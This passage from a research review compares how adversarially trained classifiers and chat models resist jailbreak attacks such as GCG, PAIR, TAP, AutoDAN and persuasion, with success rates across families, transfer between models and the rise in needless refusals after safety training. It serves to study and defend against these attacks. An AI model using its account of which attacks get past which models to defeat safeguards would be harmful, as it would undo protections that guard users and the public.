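2. They draw 1,000 examples, some from the pool and the rest from the clean set.
3. They train the model on those 1,000 examples and save a copy for testing.

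The first round uses 200 attacked and 800 clean examples, the second 400 and 600, and the third 600 and 400. Every later round uses 800 attacked and 200 clean. By the fourth round, the pool holds more examples than the researchers need, so they favour those that are recent or that the model still handles badly. They rank the pool by recency and by loss, then average the two ranks. An example's chance of selection halves for about every 140 places down the averaged ranking.

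The attack also grows stronger. Each training round contains many steps of GCG (the attack's own rounds). In round $r$ of $R$, the attack runs

$$k = 8 + 56\,\frac{r}{R}$$

steps. With eight rounds, as for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, that means 15 steps in the first round, 22 in the second and 64 in the last. If the strength stayed fixed, the attack would hardly ever succeed in later rounds, and the model would have little left to learn from.

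Smaller Pythia models train for more rounds, from 5 for the largest to 60 for the smallest, so that every size uses a similar amount of compute. In the same round, larger models therefore face longer attacks. In round 5, the largest model trains on 64-step attacks, the 1-billion-parameter one on 43-step attacks and the smallest on attacks of about 13 steps. A larger model may seem to learn faster partly because its examples are harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because larger models still learned from fewer examples in the 2024 version of the study, which used ten-step attacks at every size.

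Nearly all the compute goes into finding attacks. For the 1-billion-parameter model, eight rounds with 200 examples each take a total of 63,200 GCG steps. By the usual estimates, these steps use about 345 times as much compute as training on the 8,000 examples.

### What the two families share

The table compares the findings for GCG-trained classifiers. A dash means that the study's appendix gives no result.

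| | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models need fewer attacked examples | Yes (Spam, IMDB) | Yes (Spam, Harmless) |
| Larger models need more compute in total | Yes (Spam, IMDB) | Yes (Spam, Harmless) |
| All sizes improve at similar rates | Yes (Spam) | Yes (Harmless) |
| Protection extends to 128-step GCG | Yes, and larger models keep their lead | Yes, with less difference between sizes |
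| Protection extends to BEAST | – | Yes |
| Protection extends to tokens inserted near the end | Yes on Spam, even for small models | Yes on Spam; on Harmless, not at 0.5 billion parameters |
| Protection extends to tokens placed in front | Hardly (IMDB, Harmless) | – |

Larger models need fewer examples, although all sizes improve at similar rates. A model that starts out more robust and improves at the same rate will reach any given target sooner, and in Pythia the larger models start out more robust on average.

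A larger model needs fewer examples, but each one takes more compute, so protecting it doesn't take less compute overall. In the 2024 version, for example, a Pythia model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million was after four. The smaller model also used about 9% less training compute, measured as parameters times batches (51.0 billion against 55.9 billion).

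That calculation leaves out the search for attacks. If the search takes the same number of steps per round at both sizes, its compute is proportional to parameters times rounds, which is 141 million for the small model and 179 million for the large one. The small model's search then uses about 21% less compute. Someone with a fixed amount of compute might do better to train a small model for longer, at least until it stops improving. In the 2024 experiments, which ran for up to 30 rounds, larger models seemed to level off at a lower attack success rate.

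The agreement on rates of improvement is weaker than the table suggests. The published curves show Pythia on Spam and Qwen2.5 on Harmless, so the tasks differ as well as the families. Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes could also explain why its larger models have a smaller lead under 128-step GCG.

### Attacks the models did not train on

Training against GCG with at most 64 steps protects both families against GCG with 128 steps. It also protects Qwen2.5 against BEAST, which is encouraging because BEAST, unlike GCG, doesn't use gradients. But both attacks put their tokens at the end of the text, and protection is less reliable when the tokens go elsewhere.

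Howe and colleagues inserted the ten tokens 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies between examples, so that a little ordinary text followed them. After training on suffixes, even the smallest models resisted this attack better on Spam, but on Harmless, a model with 0.5 billion parameters did not. The researchers point out that Pythia models of about that size also improve on Spam, so the task seems to matter more here than the family.

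Training on suffixes gave Pythia hardly any protection against prefixes. The models may learn to discount whatever comes last, which would protect against a suffix, and partly against an insertion near the end, but not against a prefix. The architecture may also contribute, because in a decoder-only transformer a suffix can't change how the model represents the text before it, whereas a prefix can affect everything that follows. Qwen2.5, Mistral and LLaMA are also decoder-only, so they could well have the same weakness, but this needs to be tested.

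### Does the attacker or the defender gain more from extra compute?

Howe and colleagues also asked how much more an attacker has to spend when the defender trains for longer. Write $D$ for the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, and $A$ for the compute an attacker needs per input to reach a 2% success rate. On logarithmic axes, the relation is roughly

$$\log_{10} A = s\log_{10} D + c.$$

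If the slope $s$ is 1, doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to double theirs. A slope below 1 favours the attacker. With $s = 0.5$, for example, a defender who uses a hundred times as much compute only forces the attacker to use ten times as much.

The paper found that attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did for every model studied. It suggests that larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the model sizes trained.

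The slope describes how the balance shifts as both sides use more compute, and it can favour the attacker even when attacks still take a lot of compute. In the eight-round example, the defender uses about as much compute as 500 attacks of 128 steps. But the defender does this only once, while the attacker needs more compute for each new input unless a suffix can be reused. The slope may also be somewhat too low, because the method returns no value when an attack never reaches 2%, so the copies of a model that are hardest to attack can drop out of the plot.

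The study measured the balance for Pythia on Spam and IMDB under GCG, and on those two tasks plus Harmless under the insertion attack. Other plots cover Spam and Harmless under GCG, the insertion attack and BEAST. Their captions don't name the model family, but it is probably Qwen2.5, because Spam and Harmless are the only classification tasks on which the study reports attacks against Qwen2.5. None of these measurements involves a chat model.

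### Opposite findings within Pythia

The two versions of the study give conflicting results for Pythia trained on random suffixes and then attacked with GCG. This defence would take little compute if it worked, because generating random suffixes requires no gradients.

In the 2024 version, larger models benefited more. The attack success rate fell below 25% within four rounds for every model above 100 million parameters, while the best of the smaller models was still near 70% after ten. The researchers suggested that this kind of transfer might emerge only in sufficiently large models. The 2025 version reports that smaller models benefit more. It suggests that smaller models detect attacks by simple rules, so just seeing odd suffixes helps them, while larger models need more sophisticated examples.

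The pre-trained models came from the same suite both times, but much of the procedure had changed.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia sizes in adversarial training | 7.6 to 909 million | 7.6 million to 11.6 billion |
| Clean training beforehand | 2,000 examples, once | 20,000 examples, three times |
| Rounds of training on random suffixes | 10 at every size | 250 for the smallest, 5 for the largest |
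| Random suffixes tried per example | Up to 1,280 | Limit rises from 1,024 to 2,048 |
| Training examples per round | 2,000 clean ones plus the attacked ones so far | 1,000, of which up to 800 attacked |
| GCG steps in the test | 10 | 128 (in the plots of early rounds) |

The number of training rounds seems the most likely cause. Each round added 200 attacked examples, so the smallest model received about 2,000 in the 2024 version and 50,000 in the 2025 version, while the largest model in the 2025 version received only 1,000. The small models whose protection did not transfer in 2024 may have been trained for too few rounds.

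The stronger test could also matter, since a model that withstands ten steps of GCG may still fail after 128. The two findings may also partly describe different things. If training cut a small model's attack success rate from 95% to 45% and a large model's from 50% to 20%, the small model would improve by more percentage points, but the large one would still be more robust.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could rerun the 2025 procedure with the same number of rounds at every model size and test each model with both 10 and 128 steps. The Qwen2.5 results can't distinguish between them, because the study reports training on random suffixes only for Pythia. A change of procedure can apparently reverse a trend within one family, so if two groups get opposite results on different families, their methods may explain the disagreement.

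### R2D2 on Mistral 7B

Adversarial training against GCG is much slower for chat models. Building one attacked prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster method, R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and continues to improve them as the model changes. In each of 500 training iterations, R2D2 picks eight prompts, runs five more steps of GCG on each against the current model, then updates the model. Every 50 iterations, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

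The model learns by reducing

$$L = -\log\bigl(1-p(t\mid x)\bigr) - \log p(r\mid x) + L_{\text{chat}},$$

where $x$ is the attacked prompt, $t$ the agreeable opening that GCG tries to produce and $r$ a fixed refusal. The first term makes the agreeable opening less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which should keep the model useful.

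The researchers applied R2D2 to the Mistral 7B base model. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Only the Mistral model had trained against GCG, so these figures don't show that Mistral responds better to adversarial training than LLaMA does. A fairer baseline is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base and trained on similar conversations. The table gives success rates in per cent on HarmBench's test requests, where the GCG figures differ slightly from those above.

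| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B with R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.4 | 6.3 | 31.9 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.5 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| AutoDAN (evolves a hand-written jailbreak) | 75.6 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Few-shot (searches for examples to put in the prompt) | 63.7 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 59.1 | 47.8 | 9.4 |
| TAP (like PAIR, but explores several rewrites at once) | 67.8 | 61.9 | 9.1 |

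R2D2 cuts GCG's success by about nine-tenths and TAP's by less than a tenth. As with Pythia and prefixes, protection weakens when the attack differs from those used in training. Protection also varies with the request. GCG succeeded on none of the standard test requests but on 23.5% of requests that came with a passage of background text.

### One method on several chat models

*MIXAT* (2025) applies the same adversarial training method to six chat models, two each from the Mistral, LLaMA and Qwen2.5 families, so readers can compare how the families respond.

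The comparison includes three kinds of training. A model turns each token into a vector before processing it. *Continuous adversarial training* (Xhonneux and colleagues, 2024) shifts those vectors directly, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. This is faster than searching for tokens, but most of the shifted vectors correspond to no real text. Latent adversarial training does the same to the model's internal states in later layers. A third method trains on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests, which are real text but cover fewer possibilities.

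MixAT, the paper's own method, combines rewordings with shifted vectors. It trains on

$$\hat{x} = x' + \delta, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon,$$

where $x'$ stands for the vectors of a reworded request and $\delta$ is a shift of limited size. By default, half of the training batches start from a rewording and half from the plain request.

The test uses 40 HarmBench requests, each put to the model directly and through six kinds of attack. A request counts as a failure if any of the seven attempts draws a harmful answer. The next table gives the percentage of requests that failed, with each request accounting for 2.5 percentage points.

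| Chat model | No defence | Continuous | Rewordings | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (built on Mistral) | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 |

MixAT does best on all six models, beating the other two methods in the table by at least 42 points, which is good evidence that its advantage isn't limited to one family. The order of the other two methods changes from model to model, even within Qwen2.5. Training on rewordings cut AutoDAN's success rate against Zephyr from 90% to 2.5% but raised it against Qwen2.5 32B from 17.5% to 55%, so testing this training only on Zephyr would have been badly misleading.

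Some of these differences are probably noise. When the researchers attacked the same continuously trained Zephyr model three times, the failure rates were 70%, 40% and 55%. A ten-point gap between two middling defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better. MixAT's own results on Zephyr varied less, at 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%.

Latent adversarial training is harder to compare. A Llama 3 model released by the method's developers failed on 40% of requests, but a version trained for *MIXAT* with the public code failed on 67.5%. The paper's Qwen2.5 14B version failed on 75% and lost only two points on a set of easy science questions. Its two Zephyr versions lost 31 and 49 points on the same questions. *MIXAT* reports that the method was difficult to tune, so these differences may come from the settings as much as from the families.

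Two other results held on every model on which they were tested. Adding some GCG prompts to MixAT's training cut GCG's success rate to 2.5% on Zephyr, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B, and raised the cost of training about eightfold on each. The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes, as they are in the loop used for Pythia. Preparing them all in advance against the model before adversarial training raised the failure rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3.

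### What the training costs in usefulness

Pythia classifiers adversarially trained against GCG kept or improved their accuracy on clean inputs. But a chat model can become less useful by refusing harmless requests, which a two-label classifier can't do.

Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 scored only modestly lower than Mistral 7B Instruct on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, 6.0 against 6.5. But *MIXAT* reports that the R2D2 model answered only 33.6% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to expose needless refusals, while Zephyr answered 98.8%.

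MixAT worsens utility scores in every family, but by different amounts. The table gives scores before and after training, with MT-Bench on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Chat model | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% → 74.0% | 61.4 → 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 99.2% → 55.2% | 60.0 → 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% → 40.0% | 73.3 → 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% → 59.2% | 75.3 → 62.4 |
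| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% → 40.4% | 85.3 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% → 47.2% | 85.4 → 70.3 |

After adversarial training, Zephyr seems to refuse relatively few harmless requests, but that may be chance. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless requests. Another, trained with rewordings in 60% of the batches instead of 50%, answered only 45.6%.

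The MT-Bench losses look more systematic. The two Mistral-based models lost 7 or 8 points and the others 13 to 23. Needless refusals can't explain most of this, because Qwen2.5 32B lost almost as much when it was trained on rewordings alone, and that version still answered 92% of the harmless requests. The conversation data may be the reason. All six models trained on UltraChat, which R2D2 also used, and it may be lower in quality than the data Meta and Alibaba used for their own post-training. That could explain why the Llama and Qwen2.5 models lost more. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, no model lost more than about two points.

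One of the larger differences in MixAT's protection is between Zephyr and Mistral 7B Instruct, which both come from the Mistral 7B base model. After MixAT, Zephyr fails on 6 of 40 requests (15%) and Mistral 7B Instruct on 21 (52.5%), a larger gap than the noise in the repeated tests would explain. The two models had different post-training, and the researchers made most of their design choices on Zephyr, so the method may suit it unusually well. The result for one Mistral chat model didn't carry over to the other, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B ended up within 2.5 percentage points of Zephyr.

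## How much do safety-trained models of different families differ, and why?

Chat models of similar size can differ by more than 60 percentage points in how often a given jailbreak works. Comparisons that hold the base model fixed suggest that post-training explains much of this difference. Rankings of these models are unreliable, since two comparisons from 2026 put Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in opposite orders.

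### Six families in HarmBench

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench along with R2D2, and used the benchmark to test 18 attack methods against 33 models. Earlier studies were almost impossible to compare because they used at least nine different test procedures. With the simple string-matching judges of the time, changing the length of a model's reply could change the success rate by up to 30%. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens. They also trained a judge that counts a reply as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked, even if it did it badly, so that a weak model isn't rated as safer because its harmful replies are poor.

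In a test of four attacks on six families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, success rates differed greatly between families but stayed nearly the same as models grew within a family. However, attacks requesting copyrighted text succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because smaller ones can't recite the text. No model held up well against all the attacks, though each attack did poorly against at least one model.

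Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and procedures matter far more to robustness than size. The claim that size matters little is well supported between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 chat models that became harder to attack with GCG as they grew were smaller, from 0.5 to 7 billion. The claim that training matters more has weaker support, because released families differ in tokeniser, architecture, corpus and post-training all at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each.

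HarmBench contains one cleaner comparison, because Zephyr and the R2D2 model both come from the Mistral 7B base. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model and more than ten times as often against Zephyr. That gap is wider than the one between Zephyr and Llama 2 7B Chat.

### Small models

A much larger survey of small models also found that size matters little. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and twelve methods, including asking directly, and scored the replies with HarmBench's judge.

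The rank correlation between model size and average attack success rate was +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. A correlation of +1 would mean that the larger of any two models was always easier to jailbreak. The correlation was clearly positive for two attacks that wrap the request in a long, elaborate prompt, at +0.44 for AutoDAN and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive.

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following such prompts. In Google's Gemma-3 family, for example, neither attack ever succeeded against the 270-million-parameter version, but they succeeded 87% and 93% of the time against the 1-billion version. The researchers also scored how relevant the replies were to the request. Families that seemed to resist complicated attacks tended to give the least relevant replies, so they had probably not understood the request. HarmBench's judge doesn't distinguish this confusion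 from resistance, because a model that hasn't understood a request doesn't try to fulfil it.

The amount of training data seems to help only against simple attacks. Models trained on more tokens were less vulnerable to direct requests (a correlation of −0.49) and to PEZ, a gradient-based attack (−0.52). Training data was barely correlated with vulnerability to SimpleAdaptive (+0.15) or Crescendo (+0.14), which leads up to the harmful request over several turns. The benefit against simple attacks may not come from the data, since developers who can afford more tokens can probably afford more safety training too. Wang and colleagues call this analysis largely observational.

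Their results don't show the stability within families that HarmBench found. Averaged over all methods and models, success rates were 33% for Gemma and 61% for StableLM. But seven chat versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, differed even more, ranging from 26% to 59%. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, the rates were 40% at 0.5 billion parameters, 60% at 1.8 billion and 44% at 4 billion. Testing only one of these models would give a poor estimate for the rest of its family.

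### Newer models and conflicting scores

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models, and its results for newer ones look more like HarmBench's. Its jailbreak score combines disguised requests, encoded requests and PAIR, and runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more robust models. The table compares it with two other *aiXamine* scores.

| Model | Resistance to jailbreaks | General safety tests | Harmless requests answered |
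|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.8 | 86.6 | 78.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

The Qwen3.5 models from 4 to 122 billion parameters all score between 98 and 100 for resisting jailbreaks, while Llama 3.3 70B scores less than half that. Qwen3.5 may lead partly because it refuses more requests. Across all models, the jailbreak score correlates at −0.39 with the score for answering harmless requests, and Qwen3.5 scores lower than Llama 3.3 on harmless requests. The proprietary models' scores also include the effect of the providers' content filters, which Deniz and colleagues left on.

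A model's score can depend heavily on the kind of jailbreak. Deniz and colleagues found that a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test differed by 47 points on average. A family with the highest average score can still have a serious weakness in one category.

Qwen3.5-9B looks far weaker in another comparison. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated new jailbreak prompts, then optimised them separately against each of eleven models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. These attacks succeeded 71.6% of the time against Qwen3.5-9B, the second-highest rate of the eleven.

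Much of the disagreement must come from the attacks, since Wu and colleagues used the model's internal values to improve their prompts and Deniz and colleagues did not. This difference can't explain all of it, because Wu and colleagues' prompts succeeded 35.4% of the time even before they were improved. The two studies also used different requests and judges. One of the three aiXamine jailbreak tests uses requests from AdvBench, which has been public since 2023, so Alibaba may have trained Qwen3.5 on similar requests. That would fit the model's almost perfect results on jailbreak tests and weaker results on general safety tests, but it is only a guess.

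The ranking of the older families also changes. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 HarmBench requests. Three of the ten are closely related to models in *JailBound*. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Xu and colleagues: average of 13 attacks | Wu and colleagues: starting prompts | Wu and colleagues: optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
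| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.9 | 24.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 56.6 | 18.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 or 3.1 8B Instruct | 41.6 | 21.4 | 61.2 |

Llama is the most robust of the three in Xu and colleagues' average but the least robust to Wu and colleagues' optimised prompts. The studies used different versions of Llama (3 and 3.1) and Mistral (0.2 and 0.3), but the choice of attack probably matters more. Much of Llama's advantage in Xu and colleagues' results comes from attacks such as GPTFuzzer, which varies a stock of known jailbreaks. GPTFuzzer succeeded 23% of the time against Llama, 85% against Mistral and 87.5% against Qwen2.5. The LLM-Adaptive attack, which tunes its prompt to the model, succeeded 97% of the time against Llama, 91% against Mistral and 96% against Qwen2.5.

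Meta's safety training may have covered familiar jailbreaks well, but that would help little against prompts optimised for the model. If so, both rankings could be right for the attacks used to produce them, and "Llama is more robust than Mistral" would be incomplete unless the attack is specified.

### Successive models from one developer

A developer's newer models are often more robust. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, the score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 51.4 for GPT-4o to 90.2 for GPT-5, and from 70.5 for Claude 3.5 to 98.5 for Claude 4.5. But Xu and colleagues' attacks succeeded 35.1% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and 61.8% of the time against Qwen3-235B, a later model from the same company.

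Franco (2026) found a similar reversal among Anthropic's models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. He tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of attack: TAP, which searches through rewrites of a request, and a single attempt at persuasion. An attack counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful.

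| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is the more reliable result, because the same attacking model wrote the prompts for both. For Fable 5.1, Franco had to switch to a newer attacking model, which may have written more effective prompts, so some of the increase from 2.72% to 8.19% could be due to the attacker.

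Fable 5's lead under TAP also comes largely from attempts that got no reply. It replied to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that drew a reply, TAP succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). Persuasion success rates still differed widely among prompts that drew a reply, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. A single figure for "Anthropic's models" would hide these differences and the reasons for them.

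### What changes when the base model stays the same

To measure how much post-training contributes to differences in robustness, researchers need to compare models that share their pre-training. Different chat models built on one base are better for this than a base model and its chat version, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. Any difference between those two must come from Meta's post-training, but the base model has never learned to refuse, or even to treat a prompt as a request, so it might answer a harmful question with another question. The success rate of attacks on it would therefore depend on both its willingness to comply and its ability to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues excluded base models partly for this reason.

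Four of the eleven models that Wu and colleagues tested are chat models built on versions of Mistral 7B. The researchers' optimised prompts succeeded 50.1% of the time against Mistral 7B Instruct, 52.0% against Zephyr, 65.4% against Dolphin and 74.8% against OpenChat. The first and last of these are the lowest and highest rates among all eleven models, so post-training alone can apparently produce as much variation as the study found across models pre-trained by six developers. The four base models may not be identical, however, because Mistral AI had slightly revised Mistral 7B by version 0.3.

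Wang and colleagues compared models released before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of post-training that many developers run after supervised fine-tuning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one.

| Model | Direct requests, before and after DPO | Average of all twelve methods, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6% → 45.7% | 41.7% → 60.5% |
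| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4% → 60.0% | 53.3% → 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4% → 51.4% | 55.7% → 62.7% |

On average, all three became easier to jailbreak. Some of the models began to refuse and then complied. Wang and colleagues think the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few harmful requests. DPO on pairs that favour refusals could well have the opposite effect, so these results are better evidence about the developers' data than about DPO.

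Data from distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate the output of a larger one, can have a similarly large effect. Attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time on average against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The rates were 6.7% and 1.6% for two models of the same size whose distillation data included reasoning about safety. These models should also be tested on harmless requests, because heavy refusal training could make a model much less useful, as it did with MixAT.

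Deniz and colleagues report an even larger effect of distillation on a different kind of robustness. They tested models on reworded and lightly altered sentences from ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 cut the score from 56.9 to 2.6, although the base architecture stayed the same. Another distillation method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score only moderately and raised Qwen2.5-14B's. The researchers attribute the drop to 2.6 to a missing correction in DeepSeek's method, which leaves the model overconfident and sensitive to small changes in its input.

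The distilled model may have scored only 2.6 because it often failed to give its answer in a form that the test accepts. This is more likely than confusion, since guessing at random between positive and negative would score about 50. Comparing this score with the model's score on the unaltered sentences would show how much of the loss comes from the attacks.

Families also differ in how much a safety reminder in the prompt helps. When Xu and colleagues added one to the system prompt, the success rates of the 13 attacks fell by an average of 91% for Llama 3 8B but only 31% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Wang and colleagues found that a similar reminder worked well for families that were already fairly robust and did little for the rest. A reminder doesn't change the model itself. It can apparently trigger refusals that the model was trained to give, but it can't replace that training. A defence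 that works on Llama may therefore work less well on Mistral.

### Have newer models simply seen the tests?

HarmBench's requests are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. A model might then score well on the benchmark without being any safer elsewhere. Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways.

They first wrote a set of new requests that overlapped little with HarmBench. They measured the advantage of newer models over older ones at 40.2% on HarmBench and 36.0% on the new requests, so most of it remained.

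Qwen2.5-Max differed sharply from the average. The LLM-Adaptive attack never succeeded against it on HarmBench requests but succeeded 74% of the time on the new ones. For ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as some other task, the success rate rose from 0% to 66%. The model's resistance on HarmBench looks much more like familiarity with the benchmark than general robustness, although a change in Alibaba's filters between the two tests could also explain the difference.

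Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench itself, and compared them with o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the success rates they published, averaged over the 13 attacks.

| Model | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after fine-tuning | 56.4% → 36.0% | 62.2% → 28.2% |
| Mistral 7B, before and after fine-tuning | 63.6% → 28.2% | 55.2% → 37.1% |
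| o1-mini | 16.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning on the benchmark made both models more robust, but they were still easier to jailbreak than the two newer ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the recent gains come mainly from better data, safety training and red-teaming.

The table almost certainly contains a copying error, which weakens this evidence. The fine-tuned Mistral's 13 rates on HarmBench are identical, attack by attack, to the fine-tuned Qwen's 13 rates on the new requests, which is why 28.2% appears twice. At least one of the two sets is probably wrong. If both are excluded, Qwen's rate still falls by 20 points on HarmBench and Mistral's by 18 points on the new requests. The conclusion holds in a weaker form, because 36% and 37% are still well above the rates for o1-mini and Claude.

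The design has two further problems. First, Xu and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-7B as older than HarmBench, but HarmBench came out in early 2024 and Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 came out that December, so the model may have seen the benchmark before anyone fine-tuned it. Second, they compare the fine-tuned models with o1-mini and Claude, the most robust of the newer models. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded 61.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 61.8% against Qwen3-235B, about as often as against the original Mistral. Had they used those two models instead, they would have found no recent gain in robustness for exposure to the benchmark to explain.

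The experiment is perhaps more useful as evidence about post-training. If the less doubtful figures are right, fine-tuning on one benchmark changed success rates by about as much as the 20-point gap between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct in the same study. Since Mistral also improved on new requests, it must have learned something more general than a list of forbidden questions. Xu and colleagues don't report testing whether the fine-tuned models also began to refuse harmless requests.

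### Do the same prompts work against different families?

Two families with the same attack success rate may fail on different prompts. When Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023, they reported that a single suffix could work for many requests and transfer to other safety-trained models. Meade and colleagues countered in 2024 that such triggers are not universal. Work from 2026 suggests that transfer is common but depends on the attack and on how vulnerable the target model is.

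Xu and colleagues wrote prompts against four models and tried them on three others. They divided each attack's success rate on the new model by its rate on the original one, so a ratio of 1 means the attack worked equally often on both. LLM-Adaptive had the highest success rate on the new models, 43%, but its average ratio was only 0.46. Prompts that rely on persuasion succeeded 36% of the time, with a ratio of 0.90. Their success rate fell less because they were never tuned to one model's responses. GPTFuzzer's prompts succeeded on the new models only 8% of the time, and those of CipherChat, which encodes the request, 4%.

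Some average ratios exceed 1, and one, for an attack called DrAttack, reaches 2.62. DrAttack's success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the original models, was only 2.5%, so even modest success against another model gives a large ratio. Its prompts succeeded on only 11% of attempts against the new models, so the high ratio doesn't mean that it transfers especially well. Xu and colleagues also averaged pairs from the same family (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, for example) together with pairs from different families, so the averages don't show whether a shared family helps.

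Wu and colleagues' results allow that comparison, because they optimised prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and then ran them unchanged on other models. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over two optimisation methods.

| Target | Starting prompts | Prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7 | 43.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4 | 60.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
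| Yi-6B | 33.8 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1 | 44.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 41.2 | 19.8 |

The optimised prompts worked about as often against Llama and Mistral as against Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from the same generation as the model used for the optimisation. They worked most often against Qwen3.5-9B, but so did the starting prompts. If both columns are shares of the same set of prompts, optimisation added between 20 and 28 percentage points on every target, and sharing a family with the model used for the optimisation made little difference.

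The prompts succeeded less often against proprietary services, at 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% for GPT-4.1 and 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu and colleagues say that filters, size and safety training could all contribute, but they didn't separate these causes.

The prompts that work best on one model do not necessarily transfer best to others. Wu and colleagues tested two methods of optimising prompts. The first searches for prompts that are as effective as possible and stay effective under small changes. The second favours prompts for which small changes sharply alter the model's behaviour. When prompts were optimised on Llama 3.1 8B and tested on the same model, the first method succeeded 61.2% of the time and the second 46.8%. When prompts were optimised on Qwen2.5-14B and tested on Llama, the second method did better, with 48.3% against 34.1%. The same reversal occurred on every target.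 Ranking attacks by their success on one open model could therefore be misleading about which ones threaten other families.

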